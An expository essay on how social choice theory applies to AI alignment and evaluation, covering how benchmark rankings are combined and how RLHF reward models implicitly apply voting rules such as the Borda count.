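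Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's combined preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment, partly because developers often collect the wrong preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a system that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, but this doesn't show whether they think such a system would be right, all things considered. Similarly, if most people who label harmful text don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic remark, counting all labels equally will train the system to miss it too.

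The rest of the case concerns the goal itself. Different people's values can't be put on one scale, and no developer could work out everyone's preferences and how best to satisfy them. No company or government would have an incentive to build a system that served everyone impartially, and trying to build one would concentrate enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for each role AI plays, in the spirit of contractualism, the tradition that bases moral rules on what people could agree to. Copyright holders, for instance, might be able to veto the copying of their work, whatever the majority prefers.

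Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, also look for principles that people with different values could accept. They object that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI system affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to those parties. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process.

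*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer over the user, or the user over society. Some claims are rights, which we may not want to weigh against other people's interests at all. One example is the right to privacy, which is at stake when an assistant's honesty with its user would expose somebody else's secrets.

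On this account, the total time saved does not settle whether the hypothetical assistant is acceptable. If the ten people died because the developer skipped safety tests to launch sooner, the developer gained at their expense, however much time the assistant saved everyone else. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the answer depends on which risks a fair process would allow. That is a sensible question, but the evaluator cannot answer it until somebody runs the process.

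Defenders of aggregation can reply that principles do not remove the need to combine conflicting views. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that a "constitution", a written list of principles used to train an AI system, is a result of aggregation, and that someone must still decide what to do when its principles conflict. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles from people's reasons and values, includes fairness and consensus among its criteria for judging a constitution. But unless everyone agrees, judging the degree of consensus requires deciding how to count people who disagree.

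Contractualists may also end up aggregating. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that contractualism aims to maximise mutual benefit, defined by people's preferences or welfare, and allows that this may involve some unusual form of aggregation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would resist this, because they find contractualism appealing for avoiding any universal scale of better and worse consequences. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on such a scale. That seems right for rules about what a system must never do, but such rules give less help in choosing between two systems that both follow them, such as B and C.

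A defender of maximising total welfare can also accept constraints on it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives ways to train AI systems that maximise total welfare while keeping harm to any individual or group below a set limit. It illustrates these methods with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems (choices about whom to save when not everyone can survive).

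Suppose the bound on any user's annual risk of death from the hypothetical assistant is one in 100,000. The assistant passes if the ten deaths are spread evenly, giving each user a risk of one in a million, and fails if they all occur among the 10,000 people with a rare illness. The bound addresses much of what seemed wrong with the plain sum, but someone still has to choose it.

The developer also usually has more options than launching the assistant or scrapping it. Suppose a safety check on medical questions would take one second a day from each user and reduce annual deaths from ten to one. The lost seconds add up to about 116 years every year, while the nine people saved would gain 450 years in total. Simply adding up the gains and losses favours the check if a second of time is worth no more than a second of life. Giving extra weight to the worse off strengthens the case, and under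 limited aggregation the lost seconds don't count at all. Only strict maximin ranks the two options equally, because one person still dies and the lowest level stays the same.

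## Combining a suite of tests into one ranking

Test-makers rarely say which of these views of fairness they hold. Most rank AI systems by average score, and *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as following "unspoken utilitarian principles". The main alternative is the mean win rate, which is another name for the Borda score.

### Average scores and win rates

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark cardinal if it combines scores and ordinal if it combines rankings. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, is cardinal because it averages accuracy, while HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University, is ordinal because it uses win rates.

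Zhang and Hardt restate Arrow's theorem with tasks as the voters and use a nine-task example to show how win rates violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

| Tasks | Order of the first three systems | Order once system 4 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Three tasks | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Two tasks | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, system 1 beats system 2 on six tasks and system 3 on four, for a total of ten wins. System 2 also has ten wins, three against system 1 and seven against system 3. System 3 has seven wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each total by 27 because their formula counts each system among its own opponents. Systems 1 and 2 therefore tie at 10/27, and system 3 has 7/27.

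System 4 then enters. It loses to system 2 on all nine tasks but to system 1 on only six, so system 2 moves ahead with 19/36 against 16/36. (Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for system 1, but their rankings give 16/36.) The order of the first three systems stays the same on every task. System 4 ranks directly behind system 2 on every task, as a slightly weaker version of the same product might, so the developer of system 2 could break the tie by releasing such a version.

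### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable the benchmarks of the time were, using seven cardinal and eleven ordinal ones. They compared instability with diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the order of the systems. For n tasks and m systems, they define diversity as

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each system's total rank over all tasks and the average of these totals. W is 0 when every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. The running example has a diversity of 0.89.

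Sensitivity is how much a change can move the overall ranking without altering the ranking on any single task. For cardinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt added label noise by replacing some of the correct answers in each task's answer key with random ones, and searched for the mixture of noise that reordered the systems most. The noise could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact, and sometimes less.

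| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

OpenLLM mixed common sense, mathematics and science questions, and one of its 100 systems moved about 85 places in the ranking. SuperGLUE's eight tasks all tested language understanding, and no system moved more than nine places. Across the cardinal benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of system pairs that swapped order and at 0.77 with the largest move.

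Zhang and Hardt call label noise an irrelevant change, because it doesn't affect which system is better at a task. But it does affect how much the task counts. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a system that scored s now scores

αs + (1 − α)p

on average, where p is the score that any system gets against random answers. The second term is the same for every system, so every gap between systems shrinks by the factor α. Adding noise therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α.

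In the running example, the plain average ranks the systems C, B, A. If half the answers to the health questions become random, the ranking reverses to A, B, C. Weights of 40/40/20 would also reverse it, and few people would call that change of weights irrelevant.

The correlation of 0.96 is then much less surprising. If every task ranks the systems in the same order, no choice of weights can change the combined ranking, and the weights matter more as the tasks' rankings differ more. The experiment is still useful because it measures how much the ranking depends on weights that nobody has defended. Real answer keys also contain errors, which reduce a task's influence even though nobody decided that it should count for less.

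The experiment on ordinal benchmarks avoids this objection because it changes neither the tasks nor their weights. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the systems on each leaderboard and added whichever of the others would disturb their order most. The correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50, but on more than half of the benchmarks some system moved at least half the length of the list. However, seven of the eleven benchmarks covered 26 image generators each, so the top fifth was only five systems and half the length of the list was two places.

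### Duplicated tasks

A test-maker can also change the weights by dividing a test in two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Plain averages have the same problem.

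| Tests in the suite | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 60 | 60.3 | 61.3 | C |
| Two coding tests, one of each other kind | 65 | 60.3 | 58.5 | A |
| Three office tests, one of each other kind | 60 | 62.6 | 62.4 | B |

Anyone who publishes separate results for Python and JavaScript could turn the first row into the second without meaning to.

Rofin and colleagues offer two simple remedies. An evaluator can sort the tests into groups and give each test in a group of k a weight of 1/k, so that every group has the same total weight. The evaluator can also rank the systems on each group separately and then combine the rankings. Both work well when the duplication is obvious. In other cases, someone has to decide, for example, whether Python and JavaScript are one skill or two, which is the same problem as deciding how finely to divide occupations.

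### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a rule that handles duplicates automatically. It is based on a game in which one player picks a system and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each player may mix their choices, so the task player might pick coding half the time. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. Nash averaging uses the task player's equilibrium mix as the weights and ranks the systems by their weighted average scores. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

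With the raw scores of the running example, the task player picks coding half the time, health questions half the time and office documents never. A and C both average 60 under these weights, and B averages 57.5. The system player can guarantee 60 by picking A a third of the time and C the rest, so neither player can do better by changing its choices. If someone splits the coding test into two identical tests, the task player picks each of them a quarter of the time, and no system's rating changes.

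Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on published results for 20 players of 54 Atari video games. Most of the players were AI programs, and one was human. Researchers had reported better-than-human performance on these games, but Nash averaging put the human in a tie for first place. They concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs. That may be right, but the tie is weak evidence for it, because the method gives the same rating to every player in the equilibrium mix.

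In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) make three objections to Nash averaging. First, it ignores many tasks altogether. In the running example it ignores office documents, so results on an office worker's tasks get no weight. Second, it needs scores on a common scale. Rescaling each task in the example to run from 0 to 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with the Atari games, changes the weights to 48% for coding, 12% for office documents and 40% for health questions, and all three systems tie. Third, the result can depend heavily on which systems take part. Balduzzi and colleagues accept much of this, calling Nash averaging "a harsh master" and noting that it takes control of the weights away from the user.

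Ignoring copies is also wrong when the voters are people. If 1,000 users bring the same task to a system, Nash averaging treats them as one voter, even though the result affects all 1,000. Lanctot and colleagues similarly reject this kind of invariance because it leaves no way to give an important task more weight. But *Deviation Ratings* (2025) argues that ignoring copies lets an evaluator include all the available data without curating it. That helps when two laboratories have accidentally written nearly the same test. An evaluator who cares about users could remove such accidental copies and then weight each remaining test by the number of people it represents.

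### Treating tests as voters

Lanctot and colleagues instead propose holding an election in which each test ranks the systems, so scores on different tests don't need a common scale. The evaluator still sets the weights. A duplicated test counts twice unless the evaluator corrects for it, but some voting rules protect against duplicated systems, such as system 4 in the nine-task example.

| Rule | Always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one | Resists cloned systems | Keeps a winner on which two sets of tests agree |
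|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (win rate) | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters to anyone who merges two suites. If a system wins on the coding suite and on the office suite, one would expect it to win on the two combined. No rule without randomness can both guarantee this and always pick the Condorcet winner.

A maximal lottery avoids the conflict by giving each system a probability of being chosen, set so that no other system or mixture of systems would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. *Deviation Ratings* points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this idea in a more general form. In the game behind a maximal lottery, two players each pick a system, and the payoff is the margin of votes between the two systems.

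In the nine-task example, system 1 beats system 2 by a margin of three tasks, system 2 beats system 3 by five, and system 3 beats system 1 by one. The maximal lottery picks system 1 with probability 5/9, system 3 with 3/9 and system 2 with 1/9. Each of the three systems breaks even against this mixture. System 1, for example, gains 3 × 1/9 against system 2 and loses 1 × 3/9 against system 3. When system 4 enters, it loses to the mixture by one task on average, so it gets a probability of zero. The other probabilities stay the same, so system 2's developer gains nothing by releasing system 4.

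Lanctot and colleagues rank the systems in groups rather than picking a winner at random, which would be strange for a leaderboard. They put every system with a positive probability into a shared top group, remove that group and repeat the process with the rest. Systems 1, 2 and 3 then share first place, and system 4 comes last. This seems a fair description of the data, but a buyer who needs one system still has to choose among three.

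Rofin and colleagues tested how voting rules behave on real leaderboards. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition reversed the order of the original two. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, this happened about eight times per run under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts a system's head-to-head defeats from its victories. It never happened with average scores. However, some stable rules produced many ties. The minimax rule, which ranks systems by their worst head-to-head defeat, was about as stable as Copeland but left 21 systems tied on GLUE.

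The human baseline on GLUE rose by as many as 13 places when Rofin and colleagues replaced the average with a voting rule. It came second when they counted only how many tasks each competitor did best on, because people did best on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules they compared put a different system first than the average did.

### When the rankings fit together

One requirement in Arrow's theorem is that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that real tests don't produce every combination, and identifies three patterns under which simple majority voting meets all of Arrow's other requirements.

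- Single-peaked rankings. The systems can stand in a line such that each voter has one favourite and likes systems less the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings. Any set of three or more systems splits into two groups such that every voter places one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
- Rankings that are close together. Any two voters disagree about at most one pair of systems.

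The guarantees for the first two patterns need an odd number of voters.

The running example is single-peaked when the systems are placed in the order A, B, C. Coding ranks them A, B, C, so its ranking peaks at the left end and falls steadily to the right. Health questions rank them C, B, A, the reverse. Office documents rank them B, C, A, so their ranking peaks in the middle and falls on both sides. The majority ranking is B, C, A, with no circle.

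Majority preferences cannot form a cycle here because of the middle voter. When the voters are ordered by their favourite systems, the middle one is office documents, whose favourite is B. Against any system to the left of B, a majority prefers B, made up of the middle voter and everyone to its right. The same argument works in reverse for systems to the right of B. So B beats every other system, and one can then remove B and repeat the argument for the remaining systems.

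A single improvement can break this pattern. When A's developer raises its health score from 40 to 60, the ranking on health questions becomes C, A, B, and each system is now last on one task. But if rankings are single-peaked, the middle system in a line of three can never be last, because one of its neighbours is always further from the favourite. So no ordering of the three systems makes all the rankings single-peaked, and the majorities form the cycle described earlier.

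Gordienko and colleagues looked for the three patterns in real data. They used measures of performance on one dataset, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, as the voters, rather than separate tasks. Their main data came from HELM's results on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. They also used PMLB and OpenML, which are collections of datasets for comparing simpler machine-learning methods. The percentages below are shares of the cases tested, with three measures in each.

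| Data | At least one pattern holds | Majority ranking has no circle | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

Coherent majority rankings are thus much more common than the three patterns that guarantee them. Rankings on HELM MMLU were also more orderly than random ones. With three systems and three measures, 93% were single-peaked, compared with 78% at random.

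But the patterns were most common when the measures differed little. Nearly 100% of cases were single-peaked with three accuracy measures, which differed mainly in how strictly they matched the correct answer. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share fell to 40%. It was also lower for larger groups of systems, at 23% for nine systems and three measures. Tasks from different kinds of users probably resemble the mix of accuracy and efficiency measures more than the three accuracy measures, so Arrow's theorem remains a practical problem for general leaderboards.

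When none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority ranking directly, then checking whether one system beats all the others. If neither works, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. The shortlist left out at least one system on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets that reached this step. But it can fail badly, as in the nine-task example, where system 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4, 4 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. The shortlist there contains all four systems, including one that is worse than system 2 on every task.

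Even a coherent ranking depends on the weights. Gordienko and colleagues note that an evaluator can give a voter more weight by repeating its ranking, which keeps single-peaked rankings single-peaked. If coding counts three times in the running example and the other tasks once each, the majority ranking is A, B, C. If health questions count three times instead, it is C, B, A. Both rankings are free of circles, and each matches the ranking of the task with the most weight.

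### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level, uses neither votes nor an average of scores. It fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, the predicted score of system m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the system's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of all three that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

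Epoch AI uses its index to compare systems that never took the same test. The 2025 data covered 179 systems and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, the current version uses Bayesian statistics, which track uncertainty, and item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

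The data cannot fix the scale, because predictions stay the same when all the capabilities and difficulties are stretched or shifted together and the slopes are adjusted to match. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. A two-point lead is therefore a tenth of the gap between those two systems, and does not correspond to any set amount of time saved or number of problems solved.

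The benchmarks' weights result from the fit, and nobody chooses them directly. In the 2025 version, which minimised squared errors, an extra point on a benchmark raises a system's estimated capability in proportion to the steepness of the benchmark's curve at that system's level. A benchmark on which the system scores 50% has about five times the influence of an equally good one on which it scores 95%. The weights therefore differ between systems and change as systems improve.

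The slope of each benchmark's fitted curve also affects the ranking. If scores on a benchmark correlate weakly with scores on the others, its curve is nearly flat and it has little influence. This is reasonable for measuring what the benchmarks have in common, but a test that ranks systems differently may be the one that represents an overlooked group of users. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, weights capabilities in its professional indexes by how often they appear in the work, whether or not scores on them correlate.

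Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a system can do. If it could, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because the formula predicts that a system with a higher C_m will score higher on every benchmark with a positive slope. Conflicts between users can show up only in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found such gaps in 2025, when Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images.

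When tests are strongly correlated, people who disagree about how to weight them will still mostly agree about which systems are good. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 15. Suppose two tests have equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.73. Weighting them 90/10 and weighting them 10/90 then give overall scores with a correlation of 0.82. If the tests were uncorrelated, the overall scores would have a correlation of only 0.22.

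Tests whose scores correlate may still disagree about which system is best. Much of the correlation comes from comparing old, weak systems with new, strong ones. In 2025, the ten most capable systems were within about 0.2 units of each other on Ho and colleagues' original scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. When systems are that close, a modest difference in specialisation can decide their order, as it did when Fable 5.1 led on software engineering and GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics.

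Similar results across benchmarks can also hide differences between tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which examines tests for AI agents, a single dimension explains 67.1% of the variation in scores between benchmarks but only 32.0% between individual tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from noise in single-task scores, which benchmark scores average out. The rest matters to users because they use a system for particular tasks.

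It is also unclear whether tests of economically useful work measure the same ability as other benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that two kinds of evidence conflict on this. Structural tests use the correlations between benchmarks to infer how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure, while predictive tests check whether several abilities forecast results better than a single index.

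Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared systems' capabilities with their time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. A big rise in the index is therefore good evidence that a system can do harder tasks. It is much weaker evidence of benefit to users, because the index leaves out speed and price, its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and test conditions often differ from those in which people use a system.

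Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes narrower indexes that can be more useful to someone with a particular kind of work. These keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit but estimate each system's capability from benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering or mathematics. Someone with health questions in Swahili needs an index built from tests of such questions, because a high general score is only indirect evidence of how well a system would answer them.

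## Which voting rule a reward model applies to people's judgments

Readers can challenge the weights that a test-maker publishes. Developers who train an AI system on people's judgments also apply weights, but these are hidden in the fitting procedure.

### From labels to a trained system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people give labels by choosing between two responses to the same prompt. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that these people may not resemble the system's users. Developers often pick the prompts by hand. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chose their own topics, according to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025). A language model usually writes the responses, so its tendencies determine which answers people compare.

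The developer then fits a reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Bradley–Terry fitting chooses the rewards that minimise

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

where y⁺ is the response a person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Each label adds one term to the sum, so the unit of weight is the label rather than the person.

Suppose ten people judge whether short or long answers to one kind of question are better. Eight prefer short answers and give one label each. Two prefer long answers and give ten labels each. Long answers get 20 of the 28 labels, so their fitted reward is higher by log(20/8), or 0.92. If the developer weights the labels so that each person counts equally, short answers lead by log(8/2), or 1.39.

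The mix of data has a similar effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied a dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a system into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

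| Labels used in training | Jailbreak rate | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

If we treat the two criteria as voters, each one's weight is its share of the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, judging responses by the bottom of that range cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing agreement on helpfulness. This method is close to the lowest-score rule, because a response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other gets a low score.

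In the last step, the developer trains the system to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues set out the ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. As β grows, the penalty weakens, and even a small gap in reward can lead the system to give the higher-reward response almost every time.

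### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels from different people ranks responses by their Borda scores. Mathematicians had earlier found versions of this result for sports tournaments and voting. The proof assumes that the developer knows, for every pair of responses, what share of people prefer one to the other, and that the model can give each response any reward, regardless of the rewards it gives the others.

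Fix one prompt, and let D(y) be the share of sampled responses that are y. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a lead of t. The average loss is

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero:

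D(y) Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0

This sum runs over z. Dividing by D(y) and moving the second term to the other side gives

Σ D(z) P(y, z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left-hand side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against the sampled responses. The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y. Every term on the right increases with r(y), and the function is the same for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

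If some response wins every comparison, the best fit would give it an infinite reward. Developers prevent this by adding a small penalty on large rewards. Because the penalty increases with the reward, the ranking still follows the Borda count when they compare all pairs equally often.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Two people rank red above blue and all five rank it above green, so red has 7 wins. Three people rank blue above both other colours, so blue has 6. Green has 2, from the two people who rank it above blue.

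This table gives the rewards that solve the equations above, with green's reward set at zero. The last two columns show how often a trained system would name each colour if it named all three equally often before training.

| Colour | Wins | Fitted reward | Share of answers, β = 1 | Share of answers, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1.55 | 51% | 95% |
| Blue | 6 | 1.24 | 38% | 5% |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 11% | Almost 0% |

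Three of the five people put blue first, yet the strongly trained system nearly always answers red. The fitted rewards give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the group prefer red to blue. More data from the same five people would not correct this, because the rewards already reproduce each colour's average win rate exactly.

Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher reward. Adding green gives red the higher reward, even though nobody has changed how they rank red and blue, and nobody ranks green first.

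Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count can also reward dishonest labels. If blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 wins, green rises to 5 and blue comes first with 6. Dai and Fleisig consider such tactics less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner. That seems right for one labeller acting alone, but a group that agrees on how to label a sensitive topic could still have a large effect.

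Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head majorities. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so taking majorities changes the winner to blue, even though it can look like removing noise. It also discards the size of each majority, so red's unanimous win over green counts the same as blue's narrow win over red.

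### Duplicate responses

Red's lead also depends on g, green's share of the sampled responses. If a response ties with copies of itself, red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1, so red leads only when g is more than a fifth. With one response of each colour, g is a third and red wins. If the language model writes four paraphrases of "blue" and one response for each of the other colours, g falls to a sixth and blue wins.

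Exact copies are easy to remove, but language models also produce many answers that differ only in wording. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose that adding a near-copy should barely change any response's reward, and they prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting violates this requirement.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The same model simulated three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original dataset, answers about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, answers about art did.

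Their solution weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. For example, in a square with sides of length 1, responses at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added 0.1 away, it and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Fitting with these weights kept the rewards for food, art and romance roughly the same on both datasets.

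This is good evidence that near-copies can change the top-scoring topic, but it comes from one prompt with simulated people. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim that it shows how common the problem is, and they say that real answers to this prompt might be more balanced. The weights also depend on a measure of distance between texts. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close by that measure but very different for the patient, so treating them as near-copies would be a mistake.

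### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

A real reward model can't store a separate reward for every possible response. It turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the reward from those. This lets it score responses that nobody has labelled, but the rewards can no longer vary independently.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and assumed that each person's preferences also follow such a sum. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate unanimity when the reward must take this form, whereas the Borda count always respects it. A wide family of similar fitting methods can also violate unanimity under this restriction.

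The following example uses three responses from their proof and adds a fourth, D.

| Response | Features | Value to two-thirds of people (sum of the features) | Value to the other third (minus the first feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Everyone prefers D to C. But suppose the dataset compares A with B, A with C and B with C a thousand times as often as it compares C with D. The best-fitting reward is then roughly 0.46 times the first feature plus 0.01 times the second. C gets a reward of 0 and D gets about −0.45, so the model predicts that C would beat D 61% of the time.

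The disputed comparisons among A, B and C almost completely determine the fit, which gives lower rewards to responses with a lower first feature. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement between people keeps the model's coefficients small, and comparisons that are common or between very different responses have the most influence on how the fit uses those coefficients. The mix of prompts matters for the same reason. Because prompts share coefficients, labels on coding prompts can affect rewards for medical answers, which could not happen if every response had a separate reward.

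In my example the dataset neglects one pair, but Ge and colleagues show that unanimity can fail even when everyone compares every pair. Their proof uses almost identical responses, so the reversed preference could be very slight. Dai and Fleisig suggest requiring unanimity only when everyone prefers one response by more than a set margin, which would allow reversals between responses that people find nearly equal. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that the theorem still holds with the correct value.

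Unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their coefficients. Real reward models are much larger, and developers often train the features too, so these theorems don't show how often unanimity fails in practice.

There are several partial remedies. Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted-sum rewards respect unanimity, even on pairs nobody has labelled, if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are equally far apart. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully would help. Ge and colleagues instead build the ranking from the top down. They consider responses in order of their Copeland scores and accept one for the next position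 only if a weighted sum could rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate, minimal correction to each response's reward so that the corrected rewards respect unanimous and majority preferences. The corrections cannot apply to new responses, so their method also penalises mistakes in the uncorrected weighted sum. On a dataset of people's judgments, this weighted sum broke 16.12% fewer of these preferences than a Bradley–Terry fit, a modest gain.

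### Majority cycles

No set of rewards can represent a majority cycle, however flexible the model is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two-thirds of the votes. To predict a win rate of two-thirds, the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero for any set of rewards because the cycle starts and ends at X.

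The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a tie for every pair. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that chance variation in training is then likely to put one response slightly ahead, and further training may turn that small lead into a strong preference. They recommend training the system towards a maximal lottery instead, so that it varies its answers.

Dong and colleagues also examine how the choice of features affects this problem. In their example, X has the features (1, 0), Y has (0, 1) and Z has (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish X from Z. Averaged together, X and Z win half their comparisons with Y, which hides the cycle. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, and the cycle reappears.

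A reward model's avoidable error can be split into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of rewards can match. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations, embedding loss generally fell and agreement cost generally rose as features were added. The total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

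The split is a useful diagnosis, but it doesn't show that richer features are harmful in themselves. In the three-response example, both models predict ties everywhere, so their total error is the same. Adding features leaves every earlier reward function available, so the lowest achievable error cannot rise. If the total error does rise, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting, too little data or extra limits on the rewards. A cycle in users' preferences also still exists when the model's features are too coarse to reveal it.

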